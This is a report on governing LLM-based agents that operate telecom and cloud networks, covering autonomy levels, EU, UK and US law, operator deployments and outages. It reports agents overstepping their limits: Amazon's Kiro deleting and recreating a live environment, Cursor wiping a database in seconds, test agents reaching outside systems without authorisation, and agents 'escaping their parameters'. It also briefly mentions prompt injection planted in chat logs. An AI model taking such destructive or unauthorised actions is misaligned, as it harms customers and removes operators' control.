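# Regulating AI agents that operate critical digital infrastructure

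## Network agents and the infrastructure they run

A network agent is software built on a large language model that reads the state of a communications network or cloud service, chooses tools and carries out multi-step operational work, with or without human approval. Telecom operators and cloud companies have begun to run such agents on systems that carry phone calls, card payments and emergency traffic. Most of the rules for those systems predate the agents. Legislators in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States wrote requirements on resilience, incident reporting and suppliers with human engineers and conventional software in mind. How well these requirements fit an agent depends on engineering details that seldom appear in a statute, such as which commands the agent may issue and what must happen before a command reaches a router.

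### What network operations consist of

A large network contains thousands of routers, switches, radio stations and servers, but the engineers who look after them work mostly through records and seldom touch the equipment. Devices send out counters and log messages all day, and monitoring software raises an alarm when a value crosses a threshold. An alarm that needs attention becomes a ticket, which passes between staff until someone closes it. Most repairs that don't require physical work are changes to configuration, the settings that determine how each device behaves.

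Routing, the part of configuration that matters most for what follows, determines the path that traffic takes. Because routers pass routing information on to their neighbours, one mistaken line on one device can cut off places far away. Engineers also maintain the network by upgrading software, replacing failing parts and moving traffic off a cable before a crew digs up the road.

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey based on 185 publications and standards, describes network operations as a cycle. Someone states what the network should do. Engineers turn that into device settings, test the settings against rules that must always hold, and install them in phases. They then monitor the result and reverse the change if necessary. Problems tend to start when the intention, the written configuration and the actual behaviour of the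 traffic stop matching. Even a correct configuration can do damage during installation, because devices apply it at different times, and packets may meanwhile circle between two routers or be lost. According to the survey, network failures often have mundane causes, such as a broken component, a wrong setting or a side effect of another change.

### How an agent differs from a script

Operators have automated network management for decades, mostly with scripts. A script is a fixed list of commands that an engineer writes in advance, such as moving traffic to another link if one fails. The script may contain errors, but a reviewer can read every action it could take before anyone runs it. Machine-learning tools, such as those that tune the power of a radio antenna, are harder to interpret, but they still adjust only a small, known set of settings.

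An agent chooses its steps as it works. It can read a ticket written in plain English, pick a tool, check the output and change course. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) argues that it is hard to guarantee that an agent's decisions will stay within expected limits, because its behaviour depends on the plans it generates, how it interprets context and its exchanges with outside tools.

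The line between the two is blurred in practice. *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (2026) grades systems partly by how much of the decision they make. It ranks software that only selects a ready-made workflow below software that constructs, compares or revises a multi-step procedure. One of its examples, Confucius, turns an engineer's request into a workflow assembled from existing procedures and tools, and has run in production for two years. Another, an experimental design called OSS-GPT, plans its own sequence of calls to an operator's support systems but needs a person to validate any step that creates, updates or deletes something. Both fit the definition of a network agent, which does not depend on who gives the final approval.

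Several companies are usually involved in building and running one agent. The operator runs the infrastructure and deploys the agent on it. The integrator builds the agent by combining a model with tools and permissions, then supplies it to the operator. The model provider develops the underlying language model. One company may fill more than one role, as when a cloud company builds an agent for its own data centres.

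### One fault, from alarm to repair

Suppose that a link between two cities begins to drop packets shortly after two in the morning, and that an agent picks up the alarm. The alarm carries little information: packets are going missing on this link. The agent therefore starts by reading. It queries the error counters at both ends, the strength of the optical signal, the routers' logs, the volume of traffic and the list of recent changes. In the scheme of Bilal and colleagues the software keeps an evidence trace, an ordered record of every tool call $\tau_i$ and its output $y_i$:

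$$E = ((\tau_1, y_1), \ldots, (\tau_n, y_n))$$

A reviewer can read the trace afterwards to see whether the agent had grounds for its actions, which its closing summary would not show.

The next step is diagnosis. The loss could come from a failing optical part, an overload from traffic that has shifted from elsewhere, or a mistake in a change made an hour earlier. A query is useful if its answer rules out one of these causes, and the survey recommends running at least one test that could disprove the favoured explanation before making any wide-reaching change. Without such tests, a language model may produce a coherent explanation that is only loosely based on the network in question.

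Sources also deserve different degrees of trust. A signed configuration baseline is authoritative, but a runbook, the written procedure for a known fault, may be out of date. Free text in a chat log may contain instructions that an attacker planted for the agent to follow (prompt injection), so it should never lead to a change without an independent check.

Suppose the optical signal on a link is fading. Until a technician can replace the part, the remedy is to raise the link's routing cost so that routers prefer another path. Before anything on the network changes, the agent drafts a diff, which shows the exact lines to add and remove, and a plan for undoing them. Sometimes the request is ambiguous, and two different diffs pass every check but send some traffic along different paths. Bilal and colleagues argue that the agent should then ask the engineer rather than pick a reasonable default.

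The draft then goes to checks that run outside the language model. Verification software builds a model of the network from the proposed configuration and tests whether A can still reach B, whether systems that must stay apart do so, whether traffic still passes through the firewall and whether any packet would travel in a loop. Other checks compare the change with company policy. The survey adds a simple risk score for a proposed change $\Delta$:

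$$\mathrm{Risk}(\Delta) = \alpha\,\mathrm{Blast}(\Delta) + \beta\,\mathrm{Novelty}(\Delta) + \gamma\,(1 - \mathrm{Coverage}(\Delta))$$

Blast estimates how much of the network the change could affect, Novelty measures how much the change differs from those with a safe record, and Coverage measures how thoroughly tests exercise the lines it touches. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are set by calibration. The change goes ahead only if it complies with policy, keeps the required properties and scores below the threshold for that agent's level of authority. Bilal and colleagues offer the formula as a template, not as a description of what operators do now.

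These checks cover only the properties someone chose to model, and they rely on the data the verifier holds. A change based on a wrong diagnosis or stale data can therefore pass them.

If the operator requires approval, an engineer now reviews the diff, the test results, the staged rollout plan and the conditions for reversing the change, with pointers to the evidence trace. Installation starts with a small part of the network, called a canary, and then widens. The agent watches the counters, and if packet loss continues or a new alarm appears, the network needs to be rolled back to its last known good state. The survey also proposes giving each agent a budget of tool calls, computation, time and risk. An agent that used up its budget would stop and hand over to a person.

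### A scale of autonomy

Software that only suggests the next query and software that reroutes a city's traffic may use the same language model. What separates them is permission, and Bilal and colleagues build their autonomy scale on it. They define level $k$ as

$$A_k = (T_k^{\text{read}},\; T_k^{\text{write}},\; G_k)$$

where the first set contains the tools that only retrieve information, the second contains the tools with write capability, and $G_k$ is the set of gates, checks that the agent cannot bypass. Their four levels look like this.

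| Level | Read tools | Write tools | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Search, retrieval, summaries, query suggestions | None | Source citations, redaction of sensitive data, rate limits |
| Analyst | The same, plus diagnostic tools such as dependency models and telemetry queries | None that can alter a live system without supervision | Citations to tool outputs, stop rules, escalation to a person |
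| Planner-executor | The same | Drafting of changes, and execution through a limited set of approved actions | Policy and property checks, narrow permissions, rollback conditions |
| Closed-loop controller | Continuous monitoring | Execution within a narrow range of actions | Strict limits on action, automatic rollback, constant monitors, periodic audits |

The second column groups tools that propose a change with tools that execute one, though the survey distinguishes them elsewhere. The write access that matters to the public is permission to change a live system, which an agent that can only draft diffs does not have. Once an agent has even one tool that can execute changes, staged rollout, rollback and an audit record become conditions of its operation rather than optional good practice. In a closed loop, the system detects a condition, acts on it and checks the result without waiting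 for a person.

A scale like this is practical for regulators because an inspector can look up an agent's permissions and gates, whereas a claim that the model is "reliable" is open to dispute over benchmarks. One extra permission can raise an agent's level overnight, but switching to a better model doesn't change it. However, the scale is a proposal for how to assign authority, and the survey has much less evidence for the upper levels than for the lower ones.

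The telecom industry grades whole networks and their operating scenarios on a scale from 0 (manual) to 5 (fully autonomous), set out in TM Forum's *Autonomous Networks whitepaper* (2019). At level 4, according to Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained*, the system handles awareness, analysis, decision and execution, while people still share in setting the goal. The closed-loop controller therefore comes closest to level 4 and the planner-executor to level 3, while the copilot and analyst loosely match levels 1 and 2. None of the four matches level 0, or level 5, where the system sets its own goals.

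### What counts as critical digital infrastructure

The EU AI Act uses the phrase "critical digital infrastructure", and its explanatory text, in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, ties the phrase to point 8 of an annex in another law. That law is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2557* (2022), better known as the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. Point 8 covers providers of:

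- internet exchange points, where networks hand traffic to one another
- domain-name services, which translate web addresses into numerical ones, except for operators of root name servers
- registries for top-level domains such as .fr
- cloud computing services
- data centre services
- content delivery networks, which keep copies of web content close to its users
- trust services such as electronic signatures
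- public electronic communications networks
- electronic communications services that are open to the public

This list includes mobile operators and large cloud companies, but not a manufacturer's private office network. It has no separate entry for AI model developers, although the cloud services that operators use to access models fall under a listed category.

A company in one of these categories is not automatically a "critical entity". The directive required each member state to identify its critical entities by 17 July 2026. A company qualifies only if it provides an essential service, operates and has its critical infrastructure in that state, and an incident affecting it would cause significant disruption. Governments judge significance by the number of users, other sectors' dependence on the service, the company's market share, the area an incident could affect and the available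 alternatives. A small hosting firm can therefore fall within a listed category without any government having identified it as critical. The directive's definition of critical infrastructure includes even a single piece of equipment or part of a network if an essential service needs it.

### The laws that apply

The EU adopted two complementary directives in December 2022. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive requires governments to identify critical entities and strengthen them against all kinds of disruption, from floods to sabotage. NIS2, formally Directive (EU) 2022/2555, requires essential and important entities to manage cybersecurity risks and report significant incidents. The main duties for digital infrastructure come from NIS2, because the EU considered them at least equivalent to those in the overlapping chapters of the resilience directive and chose not to apply those chapters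 to the sector.

The EU AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. High-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, logging, human oversight, accuracy and conformity assessment. A safety component is a part that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of July 2026, narrowed that definition. It also postponed the high-risk rules for critical infrastructure to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports.

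The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets security requirements for hardware and software products that connect to other devices or networks, and requires manufacturers to deal with vulnerabilities after sale. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to manage the risks of the technology they depend on, including technology they buy from outside suppliers.

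In the United Kingdom, the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 requires providers of public networks and services to identify and reduce security risks, and the communications regulator Ofcom supervises them. The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 set security duties for other essential services and some digital ones. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would amend those regulations and, according to Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, would extend direct regulation to data centres, managed service providers and certain critical suppliers. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

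The United States has no single counterpart to NIS2. The Federal Communications Commission requires communications providers to report large outages, including those that affect 911 calls. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 directs CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to write rules requiring companies in critical sectors to report substantial cyber incidents.

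### A hypothetical outage

We can compare these laws by applying them to the same hypothetical case. A telecom operator uses a network agent to manage the public network it runs. An integrator built the agent on a separate provider's language model, which the agent accesses through a cloud service. The operator has given the agent write access to routing, and no engineer approves individual changes before they go live.

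One day, without any intruder involved, the agent misreads an alarm and pushes a routing change in response. The change cuts off 300,000 customers, who can no longer make any calls, including emergency calls.

In version A, the agent rolls the change back after 25 minutes and service returns. Version B is the same except that the rollback comes after 45 minutes. Customers lose a total of 125,000 hours of service in version A and 225,000 in version B.

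## What operators let agents do in live networks

Operators announce agents more readily than they publish what those agents are permitted to do. An announcement of an "autonomous network" can mean any of four things. The agent may be on trial, working on a copy of the network, on old data or in a small test area. It may give read-only assistance, reading live data and suggesting a diagnosis while engineers carry out the repair. It may prepare changes that take effect once an engineer approves them. Or it may run a closed loop, where no one approves individual changes.

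Read-only assistance seems to be the most common use of agents in live networks. Operators now use agents to analyse network data, find faults and recommend actions, while letting them make and execute decisions alone is a longer-term ambition, as Pearce reported in *Autonomous networks are one thing* (2026). Analysys Mason's *Operators will progress from GenAI-based agents to agentic AI systems*, which looked ahead to 2026, similarly described agents that mostly respond to human prompts and can't run complex systems by themselves. This is changing, though, and Fierce Network's *AI agents raise new control questions for telecom networks* describes operators experimenting with agents that act on live equipment as well as recommend actions.

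Large agent counts are weak evidence of how much operators use agents in their networks, because most of the agents work elsewhere in the company. TeckNexus' *AI Agents in Telecom* tracked 50 operators and found 72 customer-service projects at 46 of them, with more than 80% at the two most closely supervised levels of autonomy. Elsewhere, TeckNexus mentions more than 1,000 agents at Orange Spain and 1,100 AI use cases at AT&T, but neither figure separates network operations from office work.

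### Named operators

The table sets out eight operators' positions. "Unclear" marks a point that the announcement, or the coverage of it, leaves open.

| Operator | What the software does | Write access to the live network | Who approves changes | Scale | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deutsche Telekom | Manages radio performance around large events | Unclear | Unclear | Events with more than 10,000 people | In use, authority unclear |
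| T-Mobile (US) | Adjusts antennas | Yes, antenna settings | Unclear | About 30,000 changes in one storm | Live changes, possibly closed loop |
| China Mobile | Handles faults in operations centres | Unclear | Unclear | Regions with 660 million subscribers | Closed loop claimed |
| Verizon | Works on planned configuration changes and service quality | Unclear | Unclear | Network of 60,000 sites | In use, authority unclear |
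| Swisscom | Tests a proposed change on a digital copy | None needed | No live change to approve | One past outage | Trial |
| AT&T | Gives agents evidence about the radio network | Unclear | Unclear | Showcase with two suppliers | Demonstration |
| Orange | Moves by stages from assistance to bounded action | Unclear | Unclear | None given | Stated path |
| Telenor | Runs the network with a very small staff | Unclear | Unclear | None given | Stated goal |

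Deutsche Telekom worked with Google to build RAN Guardian, an agent that looks after the radio access network, the part that connects phones to masts. According to TM Forum's *MWC laying the ground for agentic AI*, the company has cut the time it needs to manage network performance at major events from hours to around a minute, and has followed up with a second system, MINDR. The time saving doesn't show how much authority the agent has. If the minute includes making the change, it leaves little room for human review, but if it covers only the analysis and a recommendation, an engineer could still be making every change.

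T-Mobile's example involves actual changes. The company's autonomous network made around 30,000 antenna adjustments during Winter Storm Fern in January 2026, when more than a million customers lost power, according to remarks by its chief technology officer, John Saw, reported in Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*. An engineer probably did not review each adjustment, although someone may have approved the permitted range beforehand. Saw did not attribute the changes to a language model. Older machine-learning tools already tune antennas within a known range, so this may be a closed loop with no network agent in it.

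China Mobile, which makes the largest claims, reports that reaching level 4 in its operations centres cut back-office maintenance labour by more than 30% and average repair times by 30%. ovr.news' *TM Forum Tracks Telco Network Autonomy* (2026), a short digest of a trade-press interview, adds that the company's autonomous fault management covers regions with 660 million subscribers. That figure measures the system's coverage, not how many faults the software repairs without help or which commands it may issue.

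IEEE ComSoc's *TM Forum's DTW Ignite 2026* (2026) reports that Verizon applies agents to planned configuration changes, service assurance and optimisation across a radio network of 60,000 sites. Write access matters most for planned configuration changes, but "applies" could mean that the agents draft, check or install them. The article also relies partly on an AI search tool for research, so this is more a lead than an established finding.

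The remaining operators have mostly described intentions. AT&T, Ericsson and the software company Aira showed radio applications that supply agents with evidence and priorities. Philippe Ensarguet, a vice-president at Orange, outlined a path in which agents first assist staff, then recommend actions, then act within set boundaries and eventually coordinate work across the network, according to RCR Wireless News' *The Agentic Network* (2026). Orange would have to earn trust at each step. Cathal Kennedy, Telenor's acting technology chief, hopes for a network that runs like an automated car factory with 20 employees, as Fierce Network's *How automated are operator networks today* (2026) reported from a London conference.

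The data these agents read gets even less attention than the changes they make, though a wrong record can cause a wrong repair. Susan White of the software supplier Netcracker told Fierce Network that operators with several inventory systems that don't match are feeding their agents incorrect information. In a survey of 125 people at 80 companies for TM Forum's *How telcos worldwide are implementing AN*, 61% called data quality very challenging for autonomous networks, and 45% said the same of data silos.

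### What "level 4" measures

TM Forum, an industry association, introduced the industry's autonomy scale before language-model agents existed. At the time, according to Crawshaw's *Embracing Agentic AI to reach Autonomous Network Level 4*, it was unclear how an operator could get past level 2 in more than a handful of cases. The forum now says operators cannot reach level 4 without agentic AI. But its definition of level 4 requires closed-loop management, predictive analysis and continuous learning, all of which older machine-learning software can supply. A level 4 label therefore doesn't establish that a language model is involved.

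A claim of level 4 also may not cover a whole network. TM Forum presented 37 certifications in November 2025 for progress towards level 4, and operators usually claim the level for one domain or task. Gabriele Di Piazza of Blue Planet, which sells network automation software, argues that automating a single function, such as power monitoring, isn't level 4. Di Piazza also argues that operators who trusted earlier models have to build that trust again with agents, because generated configurations can contain invented details and errors can compound. An operator could reach level 4 with conventional software, replace it with an agent and keep the label, even though the old software's safety record would be weak evidence that the agent is safe.

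The most detailed recent figures come from TM Forum's report of March 2026, based on the same 125 respondents. In it, 21% said their company operated at level 3 or above overall, up from 19% a year earlier. That difference amounts to two or three respondents, so the survey can't show that the industry advanced. Nearly a third of respondents had introduced generative AI into network operations, but most were still planning to, and most were still planning for agentic AI.

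Other surveys give very different results:

- Bain's *Accelerating Autonomous Networks* found that 20% of operators reported level 4 or 5 in selected domains.
- IBM's *Navigating autonomous networks* put the share running highly autonomous networks at 6%, and expected 22% to reach level 4 within three years.
- NVIDIA's *Survey Reveals AI Advances in Telecom* reported that 88% of organisations placed themselves between levels 1 and 3.
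- An Accenture study, which Fierce Network cited alongside the TM Forum report, placed 79% of operators at level 0 or 1.

The figures differ partly because the surveys asked different questions. An operator can truthfully report level 4 in one domain to Bain and a much lower level for its whole network to IBM. That doesn't explain the gap between Accenture's figure and TM Forum's own view in March that most operators were between levels 2 and 3. By May, according to ovr.news, TM Forum was putting the industry between 1.5 and 2.1.

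Self-assessment probably accounts for much of the rest. TM Forum found its evaluation tool too subjective and too high-level, and is revising it. Formal validation adds a second assessment, but the assessors come from member companies, including IBM, that have taken the forum's training, according to Fierce Network's *TM Forum launches first industry validation for autonomous network progress*. Blue Planet's Kailem Anderson says operators publicly claim to be between levels 3 and 4, while one very large North American carrier privately admits to being between levels 1 and 2. Anderson has an interest in saying operators are behind because he sells them automation, but the carrier's anonymous admission is still better evidence than the public claims.

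### The Swisscom replay

Swisscom, Switzerland's largest telecom company, once had an outage after a routine configuration change that had passed all the standard laboratory tests. Swisscom then worked with Outshift, Cisco's unit for new technologies, to find out whether agents could have caught the mistake before it reached customers.

Their system combined AI agents, a knowledge graph (a database of how parts of the network relate to one another) and a digital twin (a software copy of the network on which engineers can safely test changes). The partners recreated the conditions of the outage and ran the original change through the validator. According to Outshift by Cisco, the tests failed and identified the exact misconfiguration responsible, and every test passed after it was corrected. Martin Gysi, a Swisscom system architect who had doubted that the project would produce tangible results,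 said it would change how the company operates networks.

The replay shows that this kind of fault is detectable in a software copy, which is useful to know when a physical laboratory has missed it. It also shows a fairly safe way to use an agent, since a validator has no need of write access to the live network. As evidence of reliability, however, one success is very weak. Suppose a validator catches a share $p$ of all faulty changes. If it catches all $n$ faults in a random sample, the lowest value of $p$ that remains plausible at the usual 95% confidence level is

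$$p_{\min} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

For $n = 1$ this is 5%. A validator that misses 19 faults out of 20 would still pass a single test one time in 20. A validator would have to catch 59 faults out of 59 to support a claim of 95% detection.

The partners also chose the Swisscom case deliberately, because the outage had happened, and investigators had already established its causes. A team that knows which detail mattered will include it in the digital copy. Before an unknown fault occurs, nobody knows which detail will matter, so a copy can leave it out, as the laboratory did.

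Replaying one bad change also doesn't show how often the validator raises false alarms. Suppose one change in 500 is faulty and the validator wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. Engineers would then face about 25 false alarms for every real fault, and they might soon start approving changes despite the warnings. One success also can't separate the agents' contribution from that of the digital copy, because ordinary verification software running on the same copy might have raised the same flag.

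A stronger test would replay a year of past changes, including harmless ones, without telling the validator's builders which had caused trouble. Running a conventional verifier alongside would show how much the agents add. Outshift calls the replay of one outage more than a proof of concept and a blueprint for the future of network operations. A single outage is too little evidence for that claim, and the partners are still exploring how to bring parts of the system into future operations.

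### Products from vendors and cloud companies

Most operators will buy agents instead of building them, so suppliers' products give some idea of what comes next. In June 2026 Nokia presented six agents built on Google's Gemini models, including one for routers and one that sorts incoming events. IEEE ComSoc says the agents process data and isolate the causes of faults, which is read-only work. Nokia is also moving its wider automation platform onto Amazon Web Services, aiming to bring customers closer to level 4.

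Ericsson sells radio network applications that check consistency, detect failures and optimise performance. It has announced an agent-based version that runs on Amazon's cloud. In June it extended its automation platform to the core network. The core handles connections for customers across the whole network, so a bad change there can do much more damage than one at a single mast.

Nokia, Ericsson and Samsung all say that the operator must stay in charge by setting the permissions, guardrails and audit trails. *The Agentic Network* (Kinney, 2026) reports that Cisco's approach to building trust includes human validation and a confidence score. Because each operator sets the permissions, a sales announcement can't show what an agent does in practice.

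In these projects, the cloud companies mainly supply models and computing. They and other owners of large data centres also run agents on their own infrastructure. Meta, for example, has a workflow builder called Confucius, and press reports have blamed an agent for an outage at Amazon Web Services. A telecom operator that rents an agent from a cloud company may therefore depend on automation in both its own network and the cloud company's infrastructure, but it controls the permissions only in its own network.

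### TM Forum's attempt to turn trust into proof

In 2026 TM Forum and IBM's research institute surveyed AI decision-makers at 130 operators. About 72% were confident that their AI was trustworthy, but only 14% of all the operators could produce evidence that an outsider could review. Newman, in *Why trust and assurance are key to AI success*, blames a gap between governance and daily operations. Companies have written rules for their AI, but their systems don't produce the records needed to check whether the AI follows them.

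Operators' deployment and governance of AI seemed to advance roughly in step in the survey, although the forum had expected deployment to be faster. But one operator's chief AI officer told the researchers that boards had never had such an appetite for risk and would accept it for the sake of a press release. Respondents were describing their own programmes, so the survey is better evidence that policies exist than that they work. IBM's Rakhee Chachra noted that regulation was associated with a stronger approach to risk, although operators in regulated markets may differ in other ways.

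At the end of September, the forum urged operators to limit their agents' authority and verify what the agents do, as Daws reported in *TM Forum calls for controls on telecoms AI agents* (2026). A week later it announced a multi-year programme with the consultancy Accenture to create a Trustworthy AI Governance Certification, which will cover an operator's governance maturity, staff readiness and accountability arrangements. According to TeleSemana's *TM Forum y Accenture preparan una certificación de gobernanza de IA* (2026), an operator would have to document who authorises an automated decision, which controls apply, how it supervises the system and what evidence remains when several agents exchange information or act. The partners have not given a launch date.

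A separate TM Forum project with Mauritius Telecom aims to develop a path to certification for how operators run AI models. The forum's Guy Lupo said in TelecomTV's *Mauritius Telecom and TM Forum pioneer trusted model-as-a-service for the AI-native telco* that trust must now be demonstrated rather than claimed.

Records of who authorised what would help later investigations, and common criteria would let a regulator compare operators. But the planned certificate with Accenture assesses an organisation, so a company with excellent paperwork could pass and still run an agent that misreads alarms, unless the final criteria include tests of the agent itself. Independence is also a problem, because operators, vendors, cloud companies and consultancies will help write a standard that some of them must meet. The forum's experience with its autonomy scale suggests that the criteria need to be specific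 enough for two assessors to reach the same result.

### Gaps that an infrastructure company reports

Kyndryl, which runs IT infrastructure for companies in many regulated industries, says it knows of no complete platform for governing agents across a company's own systems and rented ones. It places fixed rules around the agents, but calls this approach limited and reports that "agents are escaping their parameters". These statements come from Internet Security Alliance's *AI and Cybersecurity in the IT Infrastructure Sector* (2026), an account of a July 2026 talk by Kyndryl's head of strategy, Kris Lovejoy, to the industry group's board. The account gives no count of these escapes and doesn't describe how serious they were.

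Kyndryl also had not seen fully autonomous agents in production. Its customers' agents were typically semi-autonomous. This fits the evidence from telecom operators better than the level 4 announcements do.

Lovejoy also raised problems with human approval and logging, two safeguards that operators rely on. Lovejoy argued that a person dropped into the middle of a process designed for AI may provide no real control, and that companies should instead choose the points at which someone has the authority to intervene. "Changes with human approval" can describe an engineer who studies each proposed change or one who clicks through hundreds of them in a shift. Logs can show which tools an agent used, but there is no settled method for recovering what information the model had and how it was configured when it made a decision, which investigators may need to know after an outage.

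Kyndryl sells services that address these problems, so it has a reason to stress them. It also admits to weaknesses in its own operation, which vendors rarely do in a product launch.

Lovejoy also asked policymakers to require inventories of AI systems and registries of agents in critical infrastructure. Kyndryl keeps its own registry and cites it as proof that a large company can do so. No regulator appears to publish such a registry, so outsiders have to estimate how widely network agents are used from conference talks, vendor announcements and surveys. An operator that gives an agent write access without mentioning it will not appear in any of these sources. A public list of company and product names would add little. An inspector would need to know which live systems each agent can change, which checks it must pass and when the operator last changed that access or those checks.

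## Outages in which an agent was blamed

In mid-December 2025 a fault interrupted AWS Cost Explorer in part of mainland China. Customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, use the tool to track their spending, and Amazon says none of them contacted it about the interruption. Two months later the Financial Times reported that one of Amazon's AI agents had caused the interruption, and Amazon published a rebuttal. The accounts disagree about the cause but share several facts, which show what can happen when an agent has write access to a live cloud service.

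### The Kiro case

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon launched in July 2025 and sells by subscription. In December it was doing operational work on a live service, so it fits the definition of a network agent even though Amazon calls it a developer tool.

*AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, published by The Decoder, summarises a Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the computing resources and settings on which the service ran. The interruption lasted 13 hours. Several employees also described a second outage involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. One senior AWS employee said that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervening, and that the outages were "small but entirely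 foreseeable".

Amazon blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls. It said the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and did not affect computing, storage or databases. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected". The company called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Amazon described the event as brief but did not say how long it lasted.

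Amazon disputes which part of its business had the second outage, but seems to accept that something happened. It first told the Financial Times that the event had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". It then said in a public statement that the claim of a second AWS event was "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon.

In both accounts of the December case, an agent worked with an engineer's excessive permissions. The Financial Times reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person running them and gave the tools the same access as that person. Amazon's explanation, that the engineer's role was too broad, only makes sense if Kiro could use that role. The newspaper also reported that the engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require. Amazon has not confirmed this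 outright, but after the incident it made peer review mandatory for production access (permission to work on the systems customers use), which suggests that a second engineer had not already been checking such changes.

If the Financial Times' sources are right, the outage required both a role that allowed deletion and Kiro's decision to delete, so Amazon's explanation of "user error, not AI" leaves out part of the cause. Either a narrower role or a better plan from Kiro would have prevented this outage. Amazon is right that a person or any other tool could have misused the same role, but an engineer with those permissions might not have chosen to delete a live environment, and Amazon does not discuss Kiro's choice in its statement.

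Cloud engineers often delete a faulty environment and rebuild it from stored definitions, so Kiro's choice may have been less strange than it sounds. The practice is harmless for a test copy but risky for an environment in use. Kiro may have mistaken a live environment for a disposable one or underestimated how long rebuilding would take. Neither account describes the task the engineers set, the information the agent had or the alternatives it considered.

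It is also unclear whether anyone approved the deletion. Amazon says Kiro requests authorisation by default before taking any action, and that users configure which actions it can take. Either someone had switched off the request for this kind of action, or the request worked as designed and someone approved it. The senior employee's remark suggests that the engineers had left the agent to act alone, but it isn't specific enough to confirm this.

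Amazon mentioned "numerous safeguards" but named only peer review and staff training. Peer review is a sensible response, since a second engineer who sees a deletion planned for a live service has a good chance of stopping it. But The Stack noted that Amazon had not specified who counts as a "peer" or whether the rule applies to an agent's access. A reviewer who approves an agent's access once would not see the individual changes that follow. Giving the agent its own role with narrow permissions, instead of the engineer's role, would more directly address the cause Amazon identified.

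### Outdated advice in Amazon's retail business

Amazon and the Financial Times clashed again in March 2026. Amazon's retail website had had four high-severity incidents in one week, including a six-hour outage during which shoppers could not check out or see prices (Fortune, 2026). An internal briefing note had referred to a "trend of incidents" and "Gen-AI assisted changes". According to Tom's Hardware's *In wake of outage, Amazon calls upon senior engineers to address issues*, the note also listed the use of generative AI tools without fully established safeguards as a contributing factor. A later Fortune (2026) article added that CNBC had also seen the note, and that someone had deleted the reference to AI before the meeting for which the note was written.

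Amazon replied that the incidents were unrelated to one another, that AI-written code had caused none of them and that AWS was not involved. It said only one involved an AI tool, when an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI.

The company called the cause of that one incident "unrelated to AI", which is hard to reconcile with its own description of the bad advice. It seems to argue that the engineer made a mistake and that weak limits in Amazon's systems let the mistake spread. This may well explain why the outage was so large, but the mistake still came from the AI tool.

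In Amazon's account, the tool gave advice based on an old wiki page, and a person acted on it. The tool needed no write access, so even a read-only "copilot" on the autonomy scale of Bilal and colleagues can contribute to an outage. Requiring human approval would not have helped much, because a human was already making the change, but a citation showing the page's age might have helped. The same sequence could occur at any telecom operator whose runbooks are out of date.

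*An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that in April 2026 a coding agent called Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds. Nobody can review and stop a command in that time, so a check must run before the command to prevent such a loss. *When AI agents go rogue* (TechTarget, 2026) reports that agents under test at AI companies have also reached outside systems without authorisation.

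### The AWS outage of October 2025

Two months before the Kiro case, AWS had a far larger outage to which no language-model agent contributed. It disrupted Zoom, Venmo, Snapchat and Reddit, and Reuters called it the biggest internet disruption since the CrowdStrike failure of 2024, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *AWS down* (2025). A timing error in conventional automation caused the outage, and AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* gives an almost minute-by-minute account of it.

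DynamoDB is a database service on which many other AWS services depend. To reach it, software looks up its address in the domain-name system (DNS). One program, the Planner, regularly writes a new plan that lists the addresses in use. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, install the plans independently, so that one can fail without stopping the others. On the night of 19 October two Enactors got in each other's way:

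1. An Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, started to install it and ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and another Enactor quickly installed one of them.
3. The delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional address and overwrote the new plan with its old one.
4. The faster Enactor ran a routine clean-up and deleted the old plan as obsolete. Because that plan was now in force, every address for the regional service disappeared.

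The check in the first step was correct when the Enactor made it. If $p$ is the number of the Enactor's plan and $c(t)$ is the number of the plan in force at time $t$, the Enactor confirmed that

$$p > c(t_0)$$

but it wrote the plan at a later time $t_1$, when safety required

$$p > c(t_1).$$

The deletion also left the automation in a state that none of the Enactors could repair. Engineers restored the addresses by hand by 2:25 a.m., a little over two and a half hours after the start, but by then the system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost its registrations with many of them. It tried to renew them all, but took so long that the attempts expired, and it queued more. AWS had no established procedure for this, and its engineers tried several remedies before they limited incoming work and restarted selected machines. Later that morning, automatic health checks began to remove working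 equipment from service, and engineers had to switch off part of that automation as well. The event lasted about fourteen and a half hours.

### Microsoft's outage of November 2026

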